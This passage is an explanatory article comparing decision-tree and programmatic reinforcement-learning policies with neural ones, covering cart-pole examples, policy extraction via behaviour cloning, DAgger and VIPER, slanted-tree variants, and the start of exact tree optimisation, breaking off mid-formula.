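# Decision-tree and programmatic policies compared with neural policies in reinforcement learning

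## What a policy is, and what makes one readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it changes how it acts to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. A neural network usually computes that rule, and a person can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do next by reading the network's thousands or millions of weights. A smaller body of research instead uses policies that a person could in principle read through, either decision trees, which reach an action by a series of yes-or-no tests, or short computer programs.

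### The problem that a policy solves

Cart-pole is a small task that can introduce most of the ideas. A pole stands on a cart, attached by an unpowered hinge, and the agent has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard software version, gives the rules. The agent sees four numbers: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$, the pole's angle $\theta$ (in radians, zero when upright, positive when it leans right) and the pole's angular velocity $\omega$. Each starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. Every step earns one point. The episode ends when the pole tips past 12°, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so no policy can score above 500.

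Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The cart-pole state therefore needs to include the two velocities, because a photograph of a pole at 3° does not show which way it is falling.

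A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, and its return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Training methods often multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, for each step of delay. With the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ after that. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, define the two for an episode of $T$ steps in a way that comes down to one formula:

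$$Q_t^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s')$$

The Q-function $Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the reward in the present state plus the expected value of the next state after action $a$. The value $V_t^{\pi}(s)$ is $Q_t^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))$, where $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy picks, and it is zero once the $T$ steps are over. So $V_t^{\pi}(s)-Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward the agent loses by taking action $a$ once instead of following the policy. In cart-pole, this difference is close to zero while the pole is nearly upright, because the next push can make up for a bad one. Near the 12° limit, a single wrong push can end the episode and lose hundreds of points. Some methods for copying a network into a tree use this difference to decide which states the tree must get right.

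Two families of training method produce most of the neural policies in this literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the Q-function. It takes in the state and outputs one number per action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest number. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice, also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. Its policy network outputs a probability for each action, and a second network, used only during training, estimates values. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO policies with two layers of 64 neurons. Even a network of this modest size has 4,610 adjustable numbers for cart-pole, and all of them affect the choice between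 left and right.

### Classes of policy

Nothing in the definition of a policy calls for a network. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, state the learning problem as a search for the policy with the highest expected return within a class $\Pi$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right]$$

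If the policy class $\Pi$ is a neural network architecture, each setting of its weights gives a candidate policy. Research on readable policies replaces $\Pi$ with another class, such as decision trees or programs, and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged.

The plainest alternative is a decision tree. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, define one as a binary tree made of predicate nodes, which hold tests, and action nodes, which hold actions. The agent starts at the root, goes one way if the state passes the test and the other way if it fails, and takes the action it arrives at. When every test compares one variable with one threshold, the tree is axis-aligned. Here is a made-up cart-pole tree with three tests and round thresholds:

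```
pole angle > 0 ?
    yes:  angular velocity > -0.15 ?
              yes:  push right
              no:   push left
    no:   angular velocity > 0.15 ?
              yes:  push right
              no:   push left
```

Suppose the pole leans right at $\theta = 0.10$ (nearly 6°) and is swinging back towards upright at $\omega = -0.25$. The state passes the first test but fails the second, since −0.25 is below −0.15, so the agent pushes left, which slows the swing. Vos and Verwer trained a tree of the same shape, which they could describe in words as pushing towards the side on which the pole leans, whether it is falling further that way or already coming back. An ordered list of rules is similar. In *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025), the agent follows the first rule whose conditions all hold, and takes a default action if none does.

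An oblique tree allows tests on weighted sums of several variables. *Cascading Decision Trees*, or *CDT* (2020), cites a known hand-made solution to cart-pole that amounts to one such test: push right if $3\theta + \omega > 0$, otherwise left. In the state above, the sum is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the rule pushes right where the three-test tree pushed left. Plotted with angle on one axis and angular velocity on the other, the oblique test is a slanted line, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a staircase. *EVOTER* (2022) compares a tree with a different cart-pole rule, one that weighs cart velocity against pole angle, and finds that four levels of single-variable tests still follow the line badly. Researchers use the term representation gap for behaviour of a trained network that no policy in the readable class can express, and the staircase is a small example of it.

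In some decision trees, each leaf computes its action from a weighted sum of the state variables instead of storing a fixed action. This lets a small tree perform well. Vos and Verwer consider such trees harder to interpret, because the reader has to understand several linear models and know which one applies.

A linear policy drops the tests altogether. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state is the car's position $p$ and velocity $u$, and the policy scores three actions:

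```
push left:   y0 =  0.969*p - 30.830*u + 0.575
coast:       y1 = -0.205*p + 22.592*u - 0.63
push right:  y2 = -0.763*p +  8.237*u + 0.054
```

The agent takes the action with the highest score. For a car at rest at $p = -0.5$, near the bottom of the valley, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. If the car is at the same place but rolling left at 0.02 per step, the scores become 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. The arithmetic takes a minute, but the strategy is not visible in the nine constants until one subtracts the first line from the third. The difference is $-1.732p + 39.067u - 0.521$, in which velocity has by far the largest weight.

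Programmatic policies are source code. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote theirs in a domain-specific language, a small language whose grammar determines which policies can exist. In their language for a car-racing simulator, programs can use if-then-else tests to choose between controllers, and each controller computes its output from the present error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. An example that Rajabpour and colleagues reproduce aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The learner cannot write loops in this language. A language for the grid world Karel does have loops, along with built-in tests such as whether the cell ahead is clear. Other researchers use a general-purpose language. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for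 Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) contains a cart-pole policy in Python with named constants and comments. The policy predicts the pole's angle a moment ahead and takes the previous push into account to avoid switching back and forth.

That last detail needs memory, which the trees above lack. A state machine adds memory by keeping the policy in one of a few modes. Each mode has its own action, and tests on the observation trigger switches between modes. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a state machine that gets a car out of a tight parking space. It drives forward and left until the car in front is within 0.30, switches to reversing right, and alternates until it has room to leave and straighten up. Halfway between the two parked cars, either direction can be right for the same observation, so the policy uses its current mode to choose.

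### Two hard cases

How readable a policy is depends on its size as well as on whether it is a tree, a program or a neural network. A very small network can be easier to read than a very large tree.

A tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests. If it is balanced, choosing an action takes ten comparisons, which anyone can do by hand. But a person may have to check every leaf to find out whether the tree ever pushes left while the pole is falling to the right. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes between following one decision and understanding the whole model. He calls a model simulatable if a person can step through its calculations in reasonable time, and he notes that for trees the effort required for each can grow at very different rates. Trees of this size do occur. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*,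 allowed up to 1,024 leaves when they copied trained networks into trees, and the cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task required. Their pruning eventually took it from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance, and Vos and Verwer got close to the maximum return with four. Size becomes a problem well before a thousand leaves. For a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down, Vos and Verwer describe a tree of 29 nodes as possibly too large to interpret completely, although they could still identify two branches that mirror each other.

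A network with two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0,\, 3\theta + \omega)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, -3\theta - \omega)$, that pushes right when $h_1 > h_2$ is the oblique cart-pole rule in another notation. It has six non-zero weights, counting the two that compare the units, and anyone who can read the rule can read the network. Lipton concludes that no class of model is readable in itself, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Kohler and colleagues found some support for this when they rewrote trees, linear policies and small networks as plain Python. Trees did better on the time to compute one action, but the code for a network could be shorter than the code for a tree with a similar number of parameters. Both measures are proxies for the effort a person needs to read a policy, and the experiment had no human readers.

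A short policy is not necessarily readable either. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) explains a compact nonlinear cart-pole rule by its extreme cases: when the pole is falling left, the condition always holds and the cart goes left. Between the extremes, the reader has only the formula. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) defines an interpretable policy as a tree of linear threshold tests and measures its complexity by depth. Kohler and colleagues ask how one knows that such trees are interpretable, and a claim like this paper's needs an answer that the definition alone does not provide.

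### Symbolic state

Every example so far has used named inputs. The test "pole angle > 0" is meaningful because someone set up the agent's input to include the pole's angle. An observation that lists named quantities is called a symbolic state. An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives pixels instead, and readers learn nothing about the game from a test on one pixel's brightness, even if the tree is short.

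Lipton points out that a model's parts can make sense only if its inputs do, which rules out anonymous features. *ReShap* (2026) includes trees with both kinds of input. Its trees for LunarLander, a simulated landing craft, split on position, velocity, angle and leg contact. Its trees for Atari games split on sixteen features, $F_1$ to $F_{16}$, that a neural network extracts from the image. A reader cannot tell from the Atari trees what $F_7$ stands for, so these policies still depend on an uninterpreted network, which now processes the image instead of choosing the action.

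Most of this research therefore starts from symbolic states. Vos and Verwer chose test environments with informative features for this reason, and Kohler and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that represents the state as objects instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues add that symbolic states also help with verification, because proving a policy safe usually requires equations for how the world responds, and people write such equations in terms of positions and velocities. They consider the restriction to symbolic states reasonable for safety-critical systems. It suits a robot with joint sensors better than one with a camera, which needs another component to turn images into quantities. Any error that component makes passes straight into the policy.

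### The argument for readable policies

Verma and colleagues claimed that policies written as programs are easier for people to interpret than networks and can be verified with symbolic methods. Later work added other benefits, and together they form an argument, with five premises and a conclusion, for using readable policies where an agent's mistakes matter. Some parts of the argument can hold when others fail. For example, Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a solver could check, and trees of several hundred nodes met that need, though few people would care to read one.

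1. Learning methods can find a readable policy that does the task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, knew of no general method that gave both transparency and good performance in deep reinforcement learning. Demirović and colleagues warn that some environments may have no small tree that controls them.

2. People can prove how the policy will behave. A tree cuts the state space into regions with one action each, which suits existing solvers, but the proof also needs a model of the environment and is only as good as that model.

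3. The policy gives up little return compared with a neural one. On cart-pole this is easy to satisfy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 5,023 against 8,898 for the network it copied.

4. It holds up in conditions unlike those of training. Several papers report that programs do so better than networks. Rajabpour and colleagues reran such comparisons and attribute much of the difference to what the networks observed and which reward they trained on.

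5. People can actually read it. Most papers count leaves or nodes instead of asking readers, and Ringer and Tokic say of their own leaf counts that only user studies can show whether they track human understanding.

6. Therefore readable policies help people oversee autonomous agents. This needs the first premise and at least one of the second and fifth, because an overseer has to learn something about the agent from a proof or from the page. It also needs the agents that people most want to oversee to have policies that fit into a tree or a short program at all.

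## Copying a trained network into a decision tree

Deep reinforcement learning already produces networks that do many tasks well, so a common way to get a readable policy is to fit a decision tree that imitates one of them. A researcher collects states, records the network's action in each, and fits a tree that predicts those actions. This is called policy extraction, or distillation. The network is called the teacher (or, in many papers, the oracle), and the tree is called the student.

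Fitting a tree to labelled examples is an old problem with good software. Most of the work below uses CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds a tree from the root down. At each node, it tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the test that leaves the two groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini index, $1-\sum_l p_l^2$, where $p_l$ is the share of examples labelled with action $l$. For example, 100 cart-pole states, 60 labelled "right" and 40 labelled "left", have an index of 0.48. If a test sends 50 of the "right" states and 5 of the "left" states one way, and the rest the other way, the weighted average for the two groups falls to about 0.25. CART then repeats the search inside each group and never revises an earlier test.

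The fitting is routine. Choosing which states to fit is harder, and most of the progress in policy extraction has come from there.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is to let the trained network play, record every state and action, and fit one tree to the recording. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies this to a team of agents, using 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, with 50 features per state. Each agent's tree had about 1,800 tests when depth was capped at 15 and about 4,200 when it was capped at 20. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of held-out states in which the tree and the network choose the same action.

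A tree can have high fidelity on a recording of its teacher and still fail once it is in control, because its own actions determine which states come next. A good cart-pole teacher rarely lets the pole lean far, so the recording has few states with the pole at 8°. If one poor push by the tree takes the pole there, its next push is close to a guess, since CART had almost no data to fit there. A bad guess makes the pole lean more, which takes the system even further from the training data.

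*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the loss from this drift. If the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits, and can lose at most one point per step, it can lose up to $T^2\varepsilon$ points over an episode of $T$ steps, because an early mistake can affect every later step. For a 200-step episode with 1% disagreement, the bound is 400 points, which is uninformative because the student can lose at most 200. On some tasks, the loss does grow with the square of $T$.

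In their experiment with Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space, a simple linear controller learned to steer from recordings of a person driving. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of times the controller fell off, because the person's laps were all much alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake.

Behaviour cloning sometimes works, though. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) used only behaviour cloning to copy a DQN that had learned MountainCar, and the trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly outperformed the DQN. The task has only two state variables and the recording covered 1,500 episodes, so the trees were unlikely to reach states unlike those in the recording. On a wider set of tasks, Kohler and colleagues found behaviour cloning clearly worse than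 the method that Ross and colleagues proposed to replace it.

### DAgger

That method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts like behaviour cloning, by fitting a student to the teacher's episodes. The student then plays, and the teacher labels each state the student reached with the action the teacher would take there. A new student learns from these examples and all the earlier ones. After several rounds, the dataset includes the leaning poles and near-crashes that students encounter. In Super Tux Kart, the DAgger controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

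The teacher can also share control in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues tested this on Super Mario Bros., where their behaviour-cloned controller kept getting stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed Mario standing next to an obstacle. DAgger fixed this by collecting those states. A student with full control from the second round seems to have added many copies of the same stuck position to the dataset. Letting the teacher act half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

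The bound for DAgger replaces one factor of $T$ with a quantity $u$. Ross and colleagues state it for costs. For returns, with $\pi^*$ as the teacher and $\hat\pi$ as the best student from all the rounds, it becomes

$$V_0^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_0^{\pi^*}(s_0) - u\,T\,\varepsilon - O(1)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the student's class achieves on the states collected over all rounds. The last term does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, which is the largest value of $V_t^{\pi^*}(s)-Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)$. If the teacher can recover from any slip within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u=3$, the 200-step example above loses about 6 points instead of 400. If one wrong push can end the episode, $u$ is close to $T$ and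 the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

DAgger also relies on the teacher's labels in states that the teacher seldom visits. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) warns that the teacher may make mistakes there, so the extra data does not always help.

### Agreement and return

DAgger counts every disagreement the same, whether it is harmless or loses the game. Bastani and colleagues built a small decision process to show how badly this can fail. With its size parameter $k$ set to 9, the process is a row of 19 states, $s_{-9}$ to $s_9$, and the agent starts in the middle with $T=30$ steps. A side state below $s_{-8}$ is worth 30 points, and the right-hand end, $s_9$, is worth $30-\alpha$, or 29.5 with $\alpha=0.5$. All other states are worth nothing, and the episode ends when the agent collects either prize or walks off the end of the row.

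The teacher walks left to $s_{-8}$, turns down and collects 30. Suppose the student's policy class contains only "always left" and "always right".

| Student | Moves that differ from the teacher's | Return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

"Always left" matches the teacher until $s_{-8}$, where it misses the one turn that matters and so earns 0. "Always right" does the opposite of the teacher at every step up to $s_8$, but earns only half a point less than the teacher. A method that minimises disagreement with the teacher therefore picks "always left", even though "always right" earns more.

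To avoid this, Bastani and colleagues measure each action by the return it gives up, $V_t^{\pi^*}(s)-Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,\pi(s))$. For "always right" this is zero on the first eight moves, since the teacher could still turn round and reach the side state by step 25. On the ninth move, from $s_8$ to $s_9$, the agent gives up 30 for 29.5. For "always left", the entire loss of 30 falls on the move at $s_{-8}$. In both cases the losses add up to the return lost, and this holds for any student $\pi$:

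$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\!\left[V_t^{\pi^*}(s_t)-Q_t^{\pi^*}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]=V_0^{\pi^*}(s_0)-V_0^{\pi}(s_0)$$

The expectation is over the states that the student visits. In the proof, $Q_t$ expands to the current reward plus the expected $V_{t+1}$, so each $V_{t+1}$ appears once with a minus sign and again, one step later, with a plus sign. These terms cancel, leaving only the teacher's value at the start and the student's rewards.

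So a copy can be good in two senses, by agreeing with the teacher or by earning a similar return. How closely the two are related varies across ordinary tasks. In the MountainCar experiment, Dahlin and colleagues found that agreement rose steadily with the depth of the tree and predicted return fairly well. When they copied a network that drives a simulated racing car, students that agreed with it up to about 60% of the time were useless as drivers. Differences in agreement matter less when agreement is already high. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) compared cart-pole copies with 97% and over 99% fidelity, and all of them earned the maximum return. Disagreeing with an imperfect teacher can sometimes even improve the return. On LunarLander, the network averaged about 191 points, the best plain tree about 215 and the best of the slanted trees described below over 260. Picking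 the best of many trained students inflates such scores, but the ranking mostly held when Vasic and colleagues ran the selected students again.

### Q-DAgger and VIPER

Q-DAgger, the first of two algorithms by Bastani and colleagues, runs DAgger with disagreements weighted by what is at stake. The weight of a state is

$$w(s)=V^{\pi^*}(s)-\min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

which is the return that the worst possible action would lose. The corresponding bound has no $u$:

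$$V_0^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_0^{\pi^*}(s_0) - T\,\varepsilon_w - \tilde O(1)$$

The error $\varepsilon_w$ is now an average that weights each disagreement by how many points it could lose, so one that could lose 200 points counts 200 times as much as one that could lose a single point. The bound is better than DAgger's when the student makes its mistakes in states where little reward is at stake, but no better when it makes them in critical states. It also holds only with high probability and after a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$ times the square of the largest weighted loss. For 200-step cart-pole, that is roughly 1.6 billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. In practice, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds on their largest game.

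The weight is a cruder measure than the loss it replaces. With two actions, as in cart-pole, the worst action is the only wrong one, so the weight is exact. With more actions, it can overstate the loss. In the 19-state example, trying an action that a state does not offer, such as "down" at $s_0$, ends the episode. The loss from the worst action is therefore 30 in almost every state, so the weights are almost all equal and the weighted error still favours "always left", just as counting disagreements did.

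VIPER, the second algorithm, adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees. Its full loop is:

```
dataset D = empty;  policy 0 = the teacher
for i = 1 to N:
    1. play M episodes with policy i-1 and record the states
    2. label each state with the teacher's action
    3. add the labelled states to D
    4. draw a sample from D, choosing each state with
       probability proportional to V(s) - lowest Q(s,a)
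    5. fit tree i to the sample with CART
return the best of trees 1 to N
```

Resampling in step 4 applies the weights without changing CART. A state with weight 100 appears in the sample about 100 times as often as a state with weight 1, so it has about 100 times the influence on the Gini index, and CART places its tests where mistakes do the most harm. The last line chooses among all the trees because later ones are not always better. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), which extends VIPER to teams of agents, describes this step as choosing the student by its results in an additional set of episodes.

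Neither bound applies to the trees that VIPER produces. Both require a learner that, over many rounds, does nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, and the known algorithms with that property need a convex loss. The loss of a decision tree is not convex, and CART builds trees greedily. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic. The equation for lost return holds for any policy, so one can still measure how much return a finished tree loses, even though no theorem limits that amount in advance.

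When a computer can list every state, that measurement can be exact. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, copied a PPO network into an ordered list of logical rules for a key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states. A worst-case bound based only on how often the rules and the network disagree is $2R_{\max}\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and 1% disagreement, the bound is 200, as wide as the whole range of possible returns. Accounting for how much return each disagreement loses tightened the bound by a median factor of about 13,700 and made it informative in all fifteen runs. The result strongly supports weighting mistakes by the return they lose, but it depends on a complete model of the puzzle, and few real tasks have such a model.

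### How small the trees are

The main test of VIPER was Atari Pong. The teacher was a DQN that played from the screen image, while the tree received a handful of positions and velocities for the ball and paddle. The two can use different inputs because the tree needs only the teacher's choice of action and Q-values from the teacher. Bastani and colleagues grew trees to maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

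| Score (from −21 to 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

In Pong, VIPER's tree has 385 leaves for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger's has 3,984. VIPER's tree for a score of 21 is six times as large as its tree for a score of 20. In a toy version of Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent, a tree with 31 nodes was enough for a perfect score of 250. In a cart-pole variant where the cart also has to move right, a tree with three nodes, only one of them a test, was enough.

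A later test did not find the same advantage. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) compared DAgger with Q-DAgger on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees with the same number of nodes did about equally well on average. Kohler and colleagues suggest this may be because their teacher had no well-estimated Q-function, because their trees used slanted tests, or because they limited the number of leaves where Bastani and colleagues had limited depth. The last difference could matter a good deal, since a cap on leaves already restricts CART to the most useful splits. Their formula for the weight may also play a part. It subtracts the lowest Q-value from an average over actions, while VIPER subtracts it from the teacher's own value. If that is a plain average, a state with Q-values of 10, 0 and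 0 gets half the weight of one with 10, 10 and 0, although more of the actions are bad in the first state.

The two methods also differed little on simpler control tasks with DQN teachers, although some of those networks had not finished learning. The tenfold saving on Pong has therefore been shown for only one game and one teacher. There is much broader evidence for collecting states from the student than for weighting them.

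### Teachers without a Q-function

VIPER uses Q-values, but a PPO network outputs action probabilities. Bastani and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of the probability as the Q-value, $Q(s,a)=\log\pi^*(s,a)$. They take this from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so the log-probabilities of two actions differ by the same amount as their Q-values.

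In cart-pole, the weight of a state then depends only on how lopsided the two action probabilities are. A split of 60% to 40% gives a weight of 0.41, and 99% to 1% gives 4.6, so the second state appears about eleven times as often in CART's training data. This weighting makes sense if the probabilities are most lopsided where the choice of action matters most, but ordinary PPO training does not guarantee that. A network can give one push a probability near 100% in a state where the choice makes no difference, and the tree then uses a test to reproduce that choice.

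Researchers have also worked around the problem in other ways. Garrido-Merchán weighted each state by how often the teacher visits it, which needs no Q-values but ignores how much the choice of action matters there. For one cart-pole experiment, Bastani and colleagues replaced the network with a controller computed from the equations of motion. This controller has a formula for the future cost of any state, and they used the negative of that cost as the Q-value. Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, switches to plain DAgger when the actions are continuous.

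### Slanted boundaries

VIPER's axis-aligned trees can only approximate a slanted boundary with steps, and better sampling cannot change that. Vasic and colleagues illustrate this with a square grid that has an exit on each side, where the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER needed 9 nodes to represent this policy on a 5×5 grid and 21 on a 10×10 grid. On harder tasks, trees kept improving until they reached a depth of 8 on cart-pole, 20 on LunarLander and 30 on Pong.

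MoËT (mixture of expert trees) uses linear scores to select among several small decision trees. Each tree's score is a weighted sum of the features, and in the version meant for reading and proofs, the tree with the highest score chooses the action. With two trees, this is equivalent to a single tree that tests a weighted sum of the features at the root and has an ordinary tree on each side. Training alternates between fitting the trees with CART and adjusting the linear scores with a gradient step. CART gives more weight to the examples for which each tree is currently responsible, and the gradient step shifts each region toward the tree that predicts it best. This procedure replaces only step 5 of VIPER's loop.

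On the grid, MoËT found one line close to the diagonal and needed 3 nodes at every size. On cart-pole, the best model had two trees with no tests, one that always pushes left and one that always pushes right. The policy was therefore a single inequality in all four state variables, while the best VIPER tree was six levels deep. A reader of a larger mixture, however, has to work through a set of weighted sums before reaching a tree, and proofs take longer. Checking a cart-pole property took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

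INTERPRETER allows only one kind of slanted test, which compares the difference between two features with a threshold. Most people can follow "ball height minus paddle height is at most 3", but not a sum with four decimal weights. The method adds a column to the dataset for each pair of features and runs ordinary CART on the wider table, with a cap on the number of leaves. The game Seaquest has 172 features, which make 14,706 pairs, and CART ran out of memory on games of this size. INTERPRETER therefore first removes features that never change, such as the fixed horizontal position of a paddle. That leaves 54 features in Seaquest, or 1,431 pairs. After ten rounds of imitation, it converts the best tree into nested if-else statements in Python and merges redundant branches. The resulting code is short enough for people to edit by hand.

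Kohler and colleagues report that on Atari, no tree limited to single-feature tests came close to the teacher, even with many nodes, while trees with slanted tests on feature differences and up to 64 nodes matched it on six of eight games. A single INTERPRETER test cannot express the cart-pole rule $3\theta+\omega>0$, however, because the rule is a weighted sum and the test can combine the two features only as $\theta-\omega$. An INTERPRETER tree would therefore also have to approximate that line with steps.

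### Copying into a program

DAgger can also train students that are not trees. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* keeps its loop and replaces CART with a search through programs. At each position in the current program, the search removes the expression and tries every replacement up to a small size. It then keeps the version whose outputs are closest to the teacher's. Types limit the number of candidates, since a number cannot replace a true-or-false expression. The search can also reuse the removed expression as part of a larger one, so over many rounds the program can grow well beyond the size limit on a single replacement.

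The task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it, with a small neural network as the teacher. After four rounds the search had a program that did both. With $\theta$ as the angle from upright and $\omega$ as the angular velocity, it sets the torque to

$$\sin\theta\cdot\cos\!\left(e^{\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\omega+e^{2\cos\theta}-1\right)}\right)$$

This expression can be simplified because the sign is almost always 1 or −1, so the cosine takes only two values. The torque is $-0.91\sin\theta$ when $\omega+e^{2\cos\theta}$ is above 1, and $0.93\sin\theta$ when it is below. By round 56, the search had reached a program of 121 function calls and arguments that resembled the network more closely but earned only slightly more reward. The round-four program was the better choice for anyone who wanted a readable policy, but judging programs by their agreement with the network would have favored continuing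 the search.

In another run, the teacher was itself a program in the same language, so a perfect copy was possible. After ten rounds, the search had not found that copy, but it had found a program that did the task differently and could swing the pendulum up from any position.

### When the teacher is the wrong target

All these methods score a student by how closely it matches the teacher, even when a close match is impossible. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a small tree that imitates a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its few tests ineffectively. Those tests may reproduce only parts of a strategy that has to be followed as a whole to work. *SPOT* (2025) calls this problem an imitation gap. The best interpretable policy may behave differently from the best black-box policy, so imitating the black-box policy can be counterproductive.

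The 19-state example has this problem. The teacher's policy requires a turn at $s_{-8}$, but neither available student policy can turn, so the better one walks away from the teacher's prize and takes the other. A learner that tried both student policies and compared their returns would discover this in two episodes, without a teacher.

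## Training a decision tree directly on reward

Direct optimisation uses no teacher and scores each tree by the return it earns, so it can find trees that behave differently from any trained network. Trying every tree is impractical. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) estimates that a grid of 16 squares already allows about 10 billion trees with three levels of tests. Faster search is difficult because nobody can label the training data with the correct actions in advance, and a tree's thresholds provide no useful gradient for gradient descent.

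### Why the data have no fixed labels

In reinforcement learning, the best action for a leaf depends on how often the agent visits each state in that leaf, and the policy determines those visits. In ordinary classification, by contrast, the correct label for an example does not depend on the tree.

Suppose a task has two states, A and B, and the tree is a single leaf, so the agent has to take the same action in both. Episodes start in A and last ten steps.

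| State | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points, move to B | 1 point, stay in A |
| B | 0 points, stay in B | 3 points, move to A |

A tree that distinguishes the two states can earn 25 points by going left in A and right in B. A tree with one leaf must take the same action in both. Always going right earns 10 points and always going left earns 2, so the leaf should be "right". But an agent that always goes right sees only A, where going left is better because it earns 2 points and leads to B, where 3 more are available. If the learner therefore relabels the leaf "left", the agent spends nine of its ten steps in B, where going right is better. In the data from each policy, the other action looks better, so the learner has to compare whole policies, including the states each one leads to.

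### Exact optimisation

A solver can make that comparison exactly if the task has finitely many states and someone knows all the transition probabilities. Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT (optimal MDP decision trees), writes the search as a mixed-integer linear programme. This is a linear quantity to maximise under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The main variable, $x_{s,a}$, is the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

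$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,\bar R(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a} - \gamma\sum_{s',a} P(s',a,s)\,x_{s',a} = p_0(s)\ \text{ for every } s$$

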